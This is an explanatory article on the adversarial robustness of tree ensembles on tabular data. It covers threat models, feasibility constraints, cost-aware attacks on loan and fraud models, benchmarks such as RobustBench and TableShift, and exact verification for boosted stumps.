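# Adversarial robustness of tree ensembles on tabular data, and the shortage of benchmarks beyond images

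## What are tree ensembles, and what does it mean for one to be robust?

A tree ensemble is a machine-learning model that adds or averages the outputs of many decision trees. Random forests and gradient-boosted trees are the two common kinds. Lenders, hospitals and security teams use them on tabular data, which is arranged in rows and columns. Each column, called a feature, has its own meaning, type and range. One row might be a loan application, with columns for income, debt and years in the current job.

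Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a model keeps giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs. Most research on it concerns neural networks that classify images. In *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) found almost no robustness results for boosted trees, although these models are widely used. They devised a robust training method for boosted trees and compared it with neural networks on images of digits, clothing and everyday objects. That comparison is of limited use to a bank, because the columns in its data have units, some columns must obey rules, and applicants cannot change their dates of birth.

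### From one tree to many

A decision tree sends a row through a series of tests, each on a single feature, until the row reaches a leaf, which holds a number. Suppose a lender approves loans on positive numbers and refuses them on negative ones. A small tree might have three leaves:

- income below €30,000: −0.8
- income of €30,000 or more, debt below 40% of income: +0.6
- income of €30,000 or more, debt at 40% of income or above: −0.5

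The values at which the tests switch, €30,000 and 40%, are the tree's thresholds.

A decision stump is a tree with a single split. Andriushchenko and Hein write a stump on feature c as f(x) = w_l + w_r·1[x_c ≥ b], where b is the threshold and 1[…] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If c is years in the current job, with b = 2, w_l = −0.2 and w_r = 0.5, the stump gives −0.2 to applicants with less than two years in the job and +0.3 to everyone else. For a larger tree, f(x) = u_q(x), where q(x) is the leaf that x reaches and u_q(x) is the number stored there.

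An ensemble of T trees is their sum:

F(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_T(x) = Σ f_t(x)

The model classifies x by the sign of F(x). If the true label y is +1 for a borrower who will repay and −1 for one who will default, the model is right exactly when yF(x) is positive.

A random forest trains each tree independently on a random resample of the rows, considers a random subset of the features at each split, and averages the trees' scores. Averaging divides the sum by the number of trees, T, which doesn't change its sign, so the same formula applies to forests as long as the leaf scores are centred on zero.

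Boosting builds the trees in sequence and chooses each new one to correct the errors of the sum so far. For example, Andriushchenko and Hein use the exponential loss, exp(−yF(x)), in their experiments. Adding a new tree f multiplies each row's loss by exp(−yf(x)), so the row's old loss acts as its weight when the new tree is built. A row with yF(x) = −1 weighs about 7.4 times as much as a row with yF(x) = +1. Gradient boosting handles other losses by fitting each new tree to the slope of the loss at the current predictions. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are its best-known implementations.

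### Flat boxes and sudden jumps

In this example, the lender's ensemble has three parts: the tree above, the stump on years in the job, and another stump that adds 0.1 for incomes of €32,000 or more and subtracts 0.3 for lower incomes. An applicant who would default reports an income of €31,500, debt at 41% of income and five years in the job. The table shows the results of three changes to this application, each made separately.

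| | As filed | Debt at 39% | Income €32,500 | Income €90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | −0.5 | +0.6 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Stump on years in job | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Stump on income | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| F(x) | −0.5 | +0.6 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Decision | refuse | approve | refuse | refuse |

Raising the income from €32,500 to €90,000 does not change the score, but changing the debt by two percentage points moves the score by 1.1 and turns a refusal into an approval.

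In every tree ensemble, the thresholds cut each feature's range into intervals, and together these intervals divide the space of possible rows into boxes. Inside a box no test changes its result, so every tree stays on the same leaf and F is constant. F can change only where a row crosses a threshold, and any change is a jump. The lender's model has two thresholds on income, one on debt and one on years in the job, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 boxes. An ensemble with 50 thresholds on each of 20 features has about 10³⁴ boxes, too many to check one by one.

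A high score alone does not make a prediction robust. An applicant with an income of €35,000, debt at 39.9% and five years in the job gets +1.0, the highest score this ensemble can give. At 40% debt, the score falls to −0.1. Andriushchenko and Hein show the same problem on small two-dimensional datasets, where ordinary boosted models classify every training point correctly but have a decision boundary very close to some of the points. The robust models they train also classify every point correctly, with the boundary farther away.

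### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input changed within stated limits so that a model gets it wrong. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, gives the usual formal definition, in which an altered version x′ of an input x with true label y is adversarial for a classifier f if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y. For example, a fraud detector might miss a fraudulent transaction once the amount changes from 100 to 101 euros. The definition assumes that y is still the correct label after the change. This is reasonable for a photograph given a faint tint, but less reasonable for a loan application on which "employed" has become "unemployed", since the lender may now have good reason to refuse.

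The limits come from a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, what they may change and by how much. A white-box attack uses the model's internals, such as its thresholds and leaf values, while a black-box attack uses only its outputs, which may be scores or just decisions. The attacker may change only mutable features, meaning those that can be altered at all, such as declared income but not blood group.

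Domain constraints, the rules that every valid record obeys, narrow the choice further. One example is a formula linking two columns. If the lender's table also has a column for the debt in euros, the debt ratio must equal debt divided by income, so the two right-hand columns of the table above describe impossible applications. With the debt fixed at €12,915, an income of €32,500 lowers the ratio to 39.7% and raises the score to +1.0.

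The perturbation budget, ε, limits how much an input can change. Most work on trees measures the change with the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any one feature. The ℓ∞ ball around x is the set of inputs in which every feature lies within ε of its original value, so it is a cube centred on x. Using the same ε for every feature requires a common scale, and Andriushchenko and Hein rescale all features to run from 0 to 1. If the lender's incomes run from 0 to €200,000, debt ratios from 0 to 100% and job tenures from 0 to 40 years, then ε = 0.02 allows income to change by €4,000, debt ratio by two percentage points and job tenure by just under ten months, all at once. These changes are equal in size under the norm, but a loan officer would not treat them as equal.

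An input is robust at budget ε if the smallest value of yF(x′) over the whole ball is above zero. For the applicant who would default, y is −1, so the application is robust if the highest score it can reach is below zero. At ε = 0.01 the income can pass €32,000 but the debt ratio cannot drop below 40%. The highest score is therefore −0.1, and the application is robust. At ε = 0.02 it can cross both thresholds and score as high as +1.0, so it is not robust.

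Robust test error is the share of test inputs that the model misclassifies or that an attacker could make it misclassify within the budget. Robust accuracy is one minus robust test error. Robust test error is never lower than ordinary test error, because the attacker can leave an input unchanged.

### Why attacks and proofs give different numbers

Finding the true robust test error means finding the worst point in a ball around every test input. Andriushchenko and Hein do this exactly and quickly for sums of stumps, but the exact problem is NP-hard for ensembles of larger trees and for neural networks, so known methods can become impractically slow as models grow. Researchers therefore tend to bound the error from above and below.

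One way to measure robustness is to run attacks. A successful attack produces an altered input that the model gets wrong, which proves that the model isn't robust on that example. If an attack fails, the model may still not be robust, since a better attack might succeed. Attacks therefore give a lower bound on robust test error, and robustness measured this way is called empirical robustness.

The other way to assess robustness is to prove, for a given input, that no point in the ball changes the classification. A completed proof rules out every attack within the threat model, including those not yet invented. Robustness proved this way is called certified robustness. If the proof fails, the input may still be robust, because most practical proofs use approximations that overestimate what an attacker can do. Counting every unproved input as an error therefore gives an upper bound on robust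 test error.

Suppose a model misclassifies 20 of 100 test inputs, either from the start or under attack, and proofs show that another 70 are robust. The robust test error on these inputs is then between 20% and 30%. The remaining ten are undecided because the attack found nothing and the proof did not succeed. A stronger attack can raise the lower bound, and a tighter proof can reduce the upper bound. If any input is both misclassified and proved robust, there is a bug in the code.

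Published error figures can't be compared directly if one is a lower bound from an attack and the other is an upper bound from a proof. Suppose an attack on a neural network gives 22% and a proof about a tree ensemble gives 26%. The ensemble could still be more robust, with a true error of 15% against the network's 40%. A weak attack also makes a model look more robust than it is. Attacks that follow the slope of a model's output don't work on trees, because the slope inside a box is zero and gives them no direction to move in.

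Studies of attacks often report an attack success rate instead, which may use a different denominator. If the model had already misclassified 8 of the 20 broken inputs, the attack succeeded on 12 of the 92 inputs the model had classified correctly, or 13%. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that success rate and robust accuracy add up to one only when the attack starts from correctly classified inputs alone.

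### Noise, outliers and distribution shift

"Robust" has other meanings in statistics and machine learning, and a model can be robust in one of them and fragile in the rest.

Robustness to noise concerns random errors, such as a typing slip or an imprecise sensor. If the lender's three features vary uniformly at random within the ε = 0.02 ball, the model approves the application above about one time in six. An attacker limited to the same ball can get it approved every time. The gap grows quickly with the number of features that must change. If a flip requires five features to each cross a threshold, and each has an independent one-in-four chance of doing so, random noise succeeds about once in a thousand tries. A model can therefore look nearly perfect when tested with noise, even though an attacker could reliably fool it.

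Outliers cause problems during training. Under the exponential loss, a mislabelled row gains weight exponentially as the ensemble keeps predicting a different label from the one recorded, and it can pull later trees towards fitting it. Older work on "robust boosting" addresses this, often by choosing a loss that grows more slowly. As Andriushchenko and Hein stress, such methods aim at robustness to outliers or at large values of yF(x). Neither goal keeps thresholds away from the inputs, so a paper with "robust boosting" in its title may be irrelevant to adversarial examples.

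Distribution shift means that the rows a model is used on differ as a population from the rows it was trained on, whether or not anyone intends harm. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) explains how the choice of test data determines whether an evaluation includes this shift. An investigator looking for fraud among past transactions can hold out a random sample of them. A bank that wants to stop future fraud should use a temporal split, training on earlier transactions and testing on later ones, because a random split would overestimate models that exploit information from the future. A grouped split keeps all rows from one source together, so that a model can be tested on, say, a hospital absent from its training data. None of these splits involves a search for the worst case. Distribution shift and adversarial robustness overlap when fraudsters change their habits to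 get past a detector, but a test on last year's fraud contains only tricks that people have already tried.

### Trees and neural networks on ordinary accuracy

A model's robust accuracy can't exceed its ordinary accuracy, also called clean accuracy, so the clean accuracy of trees and neural networks matters when comparing their robustness. Boosted trees were long the default for tabular prediction, but comparisons that show them consistently outperforming neural networks have recently become outdated.

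Much of the change is due to tabular foundation models. These are neural networks trained once, usually on millions of artificial tables, and then applied to new tables without further training. The model takes the labelled rows of a new table as context and predicts the labels of the remaining rows in a single pass. Grinsztajn, Flöge and colleagues (2026) report in *TabPFN-3* that version 2 of their TabPFN model, published in 2025, was the first to beat tuned boosted trees on standard benchmarks. Neural networks trained separately for each dataset had also been catching up with boosted trees. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared models on 51 datasets selected from 1,053, and tried 200 random settings for most models. When models were tuned and versions of each with different settings were combined into an ensemble, the best neural networks matched or beat boosted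 trees by the middle of 2025, and foundation models led on the smaller datasets.

TabArena has a public leaderboard that ranks models by Elo, the rating system used in chess. A 400-point lead means an expected win rate of 91% in head-to-head comparisons, and a random forest with default settings is set at 1,000. The table gives the October 2026 ratings listed in *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026). It also includes ratings from BeyondArena, a 142-dataset benchmark that Purucker and colleagues built with temporal and grouped splits as well as random ones. BeyondArena sets XGBoost with default settings at 1,000, so only rating differences within a column are meaningful.

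| Model | Kind | TabArena | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | foundation model | 1,957 | 1,429 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | foundation model | 1,859 | 1,377 |
| RealMLP, tuned and ensembled | network trained on each dataset | 1,476 | 1,225 |
| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | boosted trees | 1,411 | 1,150 |
| XGBoost, tuned and ensembled | boosted trees | 1,359 | 1,113 |

Kumo-Tabular's lead over LightGBM implies an expected win rate of about 96% on TabArena and 83% on BeyondArena. RealMLP's lead over LightGBM on TabArena implies an expected win rate of only 59%, so the wide gap is between foundation models and all other models.

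The top of the leaderboard changes quickly. By 16 November 2026 it had 109 entries. A new version of LimiX-2, another foundation model, scored 1,998, and Kumo-Tabular scored 1,971. *Seldon TFM family* (Neuralk-AI Research Team, 2026) puts the team's own Seldon model fourth at 1,904, with a margin of error that overlaps those of the three models above it. The newest TabPFN is version 3.5, dated 14 September 2026, and *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026), a chemistry paper from November, still treats it as the latest. Some of TabArena's maintainers work for Prior Labs, the company that makes TabPFN, but this is less of a worry now that TabPFN is no longer in first place.

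Foundation models have had the most trouble with large tables and grouped data. In June 2026 Purucker and colleagues found them competitive or better on tables with up to 100,000 training rows, while tuned trees and ordinary networks led on larger tables and grouped data. The older methods clearly won on 42 of the 142 datasets. Jäger, Erickson and colleagues (2026) report in *TabPFN-3.5* that their model narrows the gap. Tuned conventional neural networks, not trees, still have the best scores on grouped, temporal and large data.

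Trees are still faster at making predictions once they are trained. In the same report, tuned CatBoost takes 0.04 seconds to score 1,000 rows, while TabPFN-3.5 takes 0.44. But CatBoost takes 1,346 seconds per 1,000 training rows to tune, while TabPFN-3.5 takes under two seconds to prepare. All these ratings come from unaltered records, so a model's place on either leaderboard doesn't show how it would perform under attack.

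## Why has robustness been measured mostly on images, and what does that miss in tables?

Research on adversarial inputs began with email and malware. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer who incurs a penalty for each feature he changes. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. Their attacker could add content to a file but not delete any, since a deletion might stop the malware from working. Tables also commonly have some features that are harder to change than others and some that can change in only one direction, but the image benchmarks that later became standard include neither constraint.

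### How images became the standard test

Also in 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* that pixel changes too small for people to see could make accurate image classifiers fail. An image altered to fool one network often fooled another. Readers could check the result by comparing two pictures, whereas they would have needed a credit officer to tell them whether an altered loan application should still get the same decision.

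Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made such images cheap to produce. Their fast gradient sign method needs one formula:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓJ of the model's loss J gives the direction in which each pixel must move to raise the loss, and the attack moves every pixel by ε in that direction. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made projected gradient descent (PGD) the usual test. PGD takes many smaller steps and moves the image back into the ε-ball whenever a step leaves it. Both methods rely on a nonzero gradient, which neural networks have and tree ensembles lack, so on a tree ensemble the formula returns x unchanged.

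Much of the work on robustness used two free datasets, MNIST, which has 70,000 greyscale 28×28 images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 colour 32×32 images of animals and vehicles in ten classes. Networks train quickly on both, and neither raises privacy concerns, whereas banks and hospitals can rarely publish their records. Researchers also settled on common limits for how much an attack may change each pixel, 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 on a scale from 0 to 1. There is no similar convention for how much an attack may change a value such as income in a table.

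Results on shared data were still not trustworthy, because each team chose its own attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single conference. Seven of them relied on making gradients useless to an attacker, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partly.

Croce and Hein responded with AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-Free Attacks* (2020). It runs four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step sizes automatically, one searches for the smallest change that flips the decision, and one makes random changes and keeps those that help the attack. For all but one of the more than 50 published models tested, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported,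 often by more than ten percentage points.

RobustBench (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) turned this into a public leaderboard. It began with CIFAR-10 and later added CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Every entry is tested with AutoAttack at the same budget, so the robust accuracies are comparable. To keep that attack reliable, the organisers accept only models whose gradients are generally non-zero. Tree ensembles can't meet that condition, so the leaderboard would have excluded even the robust boosted trees that Andriushchenko and Hein, two of RobustBench's creators, had published a year earlier.

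### Which kinds of data have benchmarks

Robustness benchmarks now exist for text as well as images. AdvGLUE (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) applies 14 attack methods to standard language-understanding tasks. HarmBench and JailbreakBench, both from 2024, measure how often attackers can get language models to comply with harmful requests. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), one of the few benchmarks for tables, lists nine earlier benchmarks of adversarial attacks: six for images and one each for graphs, time series and questions about pictures. None covers tables, though the list is incomplete because it omits the text benchmarks. In 2019, Andriushchenko and Hein had also found no established tabular datasets for comparing their trees with neural networks.

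Research on proving robustness has its own yearly contest, which includes more kinds of task. Entrants receive a trained network and a property, and their software must either prove that the network satisfies the property or find an input that violates it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2026 contest had 30 benchmarks with 3,618 such problems. Eleven of the 24 benchmarks in the main track involve networks that classify, detect or generate images. Others concern aircraft collision avoidance, power grids, database lookups, malware and sentences typed to chatbots. None uses credit, fraud or patient records, and every model in the contest is a neural network.

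A few of these tasks do resemble tables. The collision-avoidance networks take five numbers describing the state of the aircraft, each with its own meaning, and the power-grid networks take the electricity demand at different points. The rules that link these inputs get less attention. The perturbations in the power-grid benchmark do not exactly match physical laws, as its proposers acknowledge. Until this year, the contest's standard format could not express arithmetic constraints. Ladner and colleagues describe a new version that can, so a future contest could include problems in which one column must equal a formula applied to another.

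### What 53 studies of attacks on tables cover

The tabular literature is small by comparison. In *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023) put the number of publications on adversarial examples since 2014 at more than 10,000. Dyrmishi and colleagues searched four academic databases in early 2025 and followed citations from the results. Their review includes 53 studies, which propose 61 attacks on tabular models. It excludes papers on defences and papers that evaluate models with existing attacks, so it leaves out much of the work on robust trees.

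The reviewers did not count how many studies attack trees and how many attack neural networks, but the attack methods give some indication. Nineteen of the 61 attacks use gradients, so they cannot attack a tree ensemble directly, and 13 of those 19 are adapted from image attacks. Another 32 are black-box attacks, which could in principle target any model. Some of these query the target, while others find a record that fools a substitute model and then try it on the target. Only 15 of the 53 studies test whether an attack built on one model works on another. Authors have published code for 21 of the 61 attacks.

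The studies use 61 datasets between them, and more than half of these appear in only one study each. Cybersecurity supplies 29, finance ten and healthcare three. The other 19 range from advertising clicks to wine chemistry. The most widely used is NSL-KDD, a collection of network-intrusion records that appears in eight studies. Twelve datasets date from before 2010, including Fisher's 1936 measurements of iris flowers, for which it is hard to identify a plausible attacker. Twelve studies test on one dataset and 22 on two. Two attacks with published success rates of 80% and 60% may therefore have no dataset in common, in which case readers can't tell from those rates which attack is stronger.

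The reviewers also recorded whether each study checks that its altered records could exist and would work as an attack.

| What the study takes into account | Studies, out of 53 |
|---|---|
| Whether the attack succeeds | 53 |
| Any kind of feasibility | 44 |
| Valid types, ranges and categories | 38 |
| Features the attacker can't change | 33 |
| Relations between features | 28 |
| All three kinds of feasibility above | 13 |
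| Whether the record looks plausible | 11 |
| Whether the correct label is still the same | 6 |

The 44 studies include some that only keep each value within its range. Just over half deal with relations between columns, and a quarter deal with all three kinds of feasibility. An ℓp norm, the usual measure of change for images, is part of the attack's objective in 34 studies. Dyrmishi and colleagues suspect that researchers use it because it fits the attacks they borrowed and because no standard alternative exists.

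### Why a small change suits pixels better than columns

The ℓ∞ norm is one of the ℓp norms, which also include ℓ0, the number of features that changed, and ℓ2, straight-line distance. These norms work well for images because every pixel value is the same kind of quantity on the same scale, usually 0 to 255. If no pixel value changes much, the picture looks the same to a person, so its correct label is presumably the same. The only other requirement is that each value stays within the scale, which an attack can ensure by setting any value outside it to the nearest limit. Columns in a table break these assumptions in several ways.

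When a table's columns are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, one extreme record can set the scale. If the highest income in a lender's data is €10 million, the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change any applicant's income by up to about €314,000. If the lender removes that record and the next highest income is €200,000, the same budget allows a change of only about €6,300, even though the attacker and the remaining applicants are the same.

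Perturbation budgets designed for images don't suit columns that hold categories or counts. A column for "has a guarantor" holds only 0 or 1, and a perturbation of 8/255 turns 0 into 0.03, which is not a valid entry. It also has no effect on a tree that splits the column at 0.5. Under any ℓ∞ budget below 0.5, the model therefore looks fully robust to changes in this column, even if an applicant can change the answer by ticking a box. A column for the number of dependants, from 0 to 10, has the same problem, because a change of one dependant is 0.1 once the column is scaled to run from 0 to 1. Raising the budget ε to 1 would allow these changes, but it would also let income, debt and every other column take any value in its range.

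An attacker can change any pixel of a digital image, but many columns in a table can't be changed. Attacks usually use a mask that blocks changes to chosen columns. Which columns to block depends on the attacker. A loan applicant can misstate their income but can't edit a credit bureau's records, whereas a corrupt bureau employee can. Applicants may not see some of the columns, since lenders compute extra features from the form after they receive it. Five of the studies in the review use a strict mask that lets the attack change only features with little influence on how the object functions. This avoids absurd records but may make the attack weaker than a real one.

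A change to a loan application can also change the correct decision, and the altered row doesn't always show whether it has. An applicant who pays off part of a debt lowers their debt-to-income ratio and becomes a safer borrower, so approval may now be correct. An applicant who overstates their income can lower the ratio by the same amount but is as risky as before. The two altered rows can be identical, in which case no norm can distinguish them. Only the second is an adversarial example under the usual definition, because the correct decision hasn't changed.

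Dyrmishi and colleagues count keeping the correct label among the requirements for a realistic attack, but Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that this requirement can be counterproductive for tables. In their view, a threat is real if the attacker reaches the goal with a feasible record, even if the correct label changes. Their position makes sense for a security team that wants to know which attacks would succeed. But a study that counts approvals an applicant has honestly earned as errors will overstate the robust test error.

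Researchers also disagree about whether attacks on tables need to be inconspicuous. He et al. argue that tabular attacks should be judged on this, because any changed value in a table is easy to spot, unlike a changed pixel. Five studies in the review mention this requirement but doubt that it should apply strictly outside images. An obvious change can still succeed if software decides on a loan and nobody reads the form, though a clerk who reviews every large loan may stop an attack after noticing an odd combination of income and occupation.

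### A worked example: changing a loan

Some columns depend on others. Suppose a lender's table records the amount, interest rate, term and monthly instalment of each loan. For an amount P, a monthly rate r and n equal monthly payments, the instalment is

A = P · r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

A €10,000 loan at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of 100 / (1 − 1.01⁻³⁶) = 100 / 0.30107, or about €332.14. If an attack raises the loan by 5%, to €10,500, but leaves the instalment at €332.14, it creates a record that the lender's own software could never produce, because the valid instalment is about €348.75.

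Suppose the loan amounts in the table range from 0 to €40,000 and the instalments from 0 to €1,600. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.0125 then lets the loan change by €500 and the instalment by €20, so the valid record for €10,500 is within reach, but almost every other record within reach is invalid. For a loan of exactly €10,500, the budget allows about 4,000 instalments to the cent, from €312.14 to €352.14, and only one is correct. With rate and term fixed, the valid records form a line across the square of records the budget allows, so an attack that changes the two columns independently will nearly always produce an invalid record.

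If a study counts invalid records as successful attacks, the model looks weaker than it is, and the result is no longer a lower bound on robust test error. Discarding those records can make the model look much stronger than it is if the attack wasn't designed to follow the validity rule.

Ignoring the formula matters less for proofs. A proof that covers the whole square also covers the line inside it, so leaving the formula out can't produce a false guarantee for changes within the budget. The only harm is that some robust records may go unproved, because the proof fails at a point that no real loan could occupy.

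Neither approach helps with realistic changes that lie outside the budget. Suppose the applicant asks for 60 months instead of 36, which takes one click. The valid instalment falls to about €222.44, a change of 0.069 on the common scale, which is more than five times the budget. If the table codes the two terms as 0 and 1, the term also changes by the maximum amount. A model could be certified robust at ε = 0.0125 for this applicant and still reverse its decision after that click.

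### How much the rules change the results

Simonetto and colleagues build rules like this one into the definition of an attack. To the usual limit on the size of a change δ, they add a second condition, so that the set of allowed changes is

Δ = {δ : ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ satisfies every rule in Ω}

Ω can hold four kinds of rule: which features may change, the range of each feature, its type, and relations between features. Each relation becomes a penalty that is zero when the record obeys it and grows as the record moves away from it. For an equation, the penalty is the difference between the two sides. For example, a loan of €10,500 with an instalment of €332.14 has a penalty of 16.61. Under the rule that open accounts can't outnumber total accounts, a record with 12 open accounts but only 10 total accounts has a penalty of 2.

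Their gradient attack is designed to raise the model's loss while lowering the penalties. After each step, it recalculates any feature that a rule sets equal to a formula. In the loan example, it would change the amount to €10,500 and then fill in €348.75. Gradients can't handle some rules at all, so the full attack tries two gradient methods first and then runs a slower genetic search on the records where both failed.

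The experiments show how much an attack's success depends on knowing the rules. One uses data from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lender, with ten rules linking the columns. The researchers trained three neural networks designed for tables (RLN, TabTransformer and VIME) without any defence. They then took loan requests that the networks should refuse and altered them, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, to try to get them approved. The table gives the share of these requests that each network still refused. An altered request that broke a rule counted as a failed attack.

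| Attacker | RLN | TabTransformer | VIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 68.1% | 70.6% | 66.6% |
| Has the model, doesn't know the rules | 54.2% | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Knows the rules, has only similar data | 23.1% | 20.0% | 28.9% |
| Has the model and knows the rules | 0.1% | 13.5% | 6.6% |

An evaluator who ran the attack without the rules would conclude that TabTransformer and VIME lose almost no accuracy, but with the rules, both networks fail on most of the requests they had handled correctly. The simplest gradient attack cut RLN's accuracy to 1.9% when it used the rules, but without them it did not produce a single valid adversarial example against any of the three networks.

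On the Lending Club loans, knowing the rules helped attackers more than having the model. But on a dataset of phishing web addresses with 14 simpler rules, attackers who had the model but not the rules did more damage than those who had the rules and only similar data. Seven of the ten Lending Club rules are non-linear, which may make an attack that ignores them less likely to satisfy them by chance.

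The scores are also valid only if the lender checks incoming records and rejects those that break a rule. Without this check, an impossible record reaches the model, and an attacker who ignores the rules is more dangerous than the table indicates.

In the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues, 19 studies use explicit rules to enforce relations between features. Fourteen took their rules from domain experts and five extracted them from data automatically, with one doing both. Another approach, used in 13 studies, is to train a generative model on real records in the hope that its output will obey the rules without explicit enforcement. The reviewers cite one experiment in which up to 99% of the records from such models broke at least one rule. Written rules can also fail, since an incomplete list lets impossible records through and an overly strict list blocks attacks that would work in practice.

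### Counting what the attacker pays

Even when every altered record is valid, a norm is a poor guide to which changes an attacker would make. The main alternative is a cost-aware threat model, which measures a change by the money, time or effort it takes instead of the distance between the two records. An attacker with budget B can turn x into x′ if c(x, x′) ≤ B, where c is the cost of the change.

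Kireev and colleagues represent the attacker's options as a network of possible records. Each link is a change the attacker can make, labelled with its real-world cost, and an algorithm searches for the lowest-cost path from the original record to one that the model classifies differently. The network contains only feasible records, so the search accounts for domain constraints as well as costs. It uses the model's decisions rather than its gradients, so it can also work on trees.

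For example, a fraudster might apply for a €10,000 loan that he doesn't intend to repay. The model refuses the application as filed, and still refuses it if he switches to the 60-month term, which is free. If he also buys a forged payslip for €400, the model approves it. Paying an accomplice €1,500 to pose as his employer would get it approved without any other change. The cheapest successful attack costs €400, so the application is robust only against attackers with less than that to spend. An ℓ∞ budget would rank these changes differently, because the free change of term would be the largest possible, while the payslip might move income by only a tenth of its range.

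The calculation can also include the attacker's gain. If an attack is worth making only when the gain exceeds the cost, a €400 forgery is worthwhile for a €10,000 loan, which leaves €9,600, but not for a €300 loan, even if it would fool the model in both cases. Robust accuracy counts both failures equally, although the first costs the lender much more. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, in *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (2020), instead measured success by the money a bank would lose. Dyrmishi and colleagues single this out as an exception among the 53 studies.

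The cost of changing a feature is hard to determine and differs from one attacker to another. An honest borrower who switches from 36 to 60 months pays about €1,390 more in interest, while a fraudster who never repays the loan pays nothing extra. Prices for forged documents or fake accounts change, and two research teams may estimate them differently. Some studies use rougher substitutes. One attack on network-intrusion detectors weights each feature by how hard it is to modify. Two attacks on financial data allow larger changes to the features that experts consider less important, on the theory that an inspector will check them less closely. These weights measure different things, so switching from one to the other could reverse a ranking of models.

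RobustBench works largely because a shared norm lets everyone run the same test. A cost-aware benchmark could do the same if it published its costs along with the data and reported how the ranking of models changes when the costs are doubled or halved. For a lender choosing a model, approximate costs are still likely to be more useful than an exact ε that treats a changed loan term as the largest possible change.

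### Why TableShift doesn't fill the gap

TableShift, an established robustness benchmark for tables, measures robustness to distribution shift rather than adversarial robustness. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt introduced it in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023). It has 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from areas such as finance, healthcare, education and public policy. In each task, models are trained on some groups of records and tested on a group they have not seen. For example, the hospital readmission task groups patients by how they came to be admitted, and the home-equity loan task groups applicants by an outside estimate of their credit risk.

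TableShift avoids several of the problems above because all its records are real. The rows already obey rules such as an instalment having to match its loan, so nobody has to specify those rules. Tree ensembles can also be tested on the same terms as neural networks, and TableShift reports that no model consistently beat XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost.

But like other tests of distribution shift, TableShift does not search for the worst case. A lender's model could score perfectly on an unseen group of applicants even if most of them were so close to a threshold that a small change could flip the decision. The benchmark also doesn't specify which columns an attacker could change, how difficult each change would be, or what rules the changes must follow, so researchers would have to add these details before running an adversarial test on its data.

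The two kinds of robustness also relate differently to ordinary accuracy. Gardner and colleagues found that models that were more accurate on familiar groups tended to be more accurate on unseen ones, in a roughly linear pattern. Someone choosing a model for a new region could therefore do reasonably well by picking the most accurate one. Accuracy is a much less reliable guide to robustness under attack. On the phishing data of Simonetto and colleagues, the three undefended networks ranked dangerous addresses above safe ones almost equally well, scoring between 0.979 and 0.991 on a measure where 1 is perfect. After the full attack, VIME still caught 49% of the phishing addresses, while RLN caught 12% and TabTransformer 9%.

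## How is the robustness of a tree ensemble computed and improved?

The phishing figures come from attacks, so the true robust accuracy of those networks could be even lower. For tree ensembles, robust accuracy can often be computed exactly, because the scores are constant within each box and there are only finitely many cases to check. The number of cases can still be extremely large, and verification methods differ mainly in how they avoid checking every one.

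### Exact answers for stumps

An input x with label y is robust if its margin, yF(x), stays above zero throughout the ℓ∞ ball around it. Verification therefore looks for the worst-case margin:

G(x, y) = min yF(x + δ), over all changes δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Andriushchenko and Hein compute G exactly for ensembles of stumps. Each stump tests one feature, so grouping the stumps by feature turns the score into F(x) = F₁(x₁) + … + F_d(x_d), where F_k adds up the stumps on feature k and d is the number of features. The ℓ∞ norm gives each feature its own allowance of ε, whatever happens to the others. The attacker can therefore pick the worst value of each feature separately, and the minimum of the sum equals the sum of the minimums:

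min yF(x + δ) = Σ_k min yF_k(x_k + δ_k), with each |δ_k| ≤ ε

Each minimum on the right involves a single number. F_k is constant except for jumps at the thresholds of its stumps. The algorithm sorts the thresholds between x_k − ε and x_k + ε, starts with the value of F_k at the left end, adds each jump in turn and keeps the lowest total. Sorting is the slowest step, so an ensemble of T stumps takes O(T log T) time per input.

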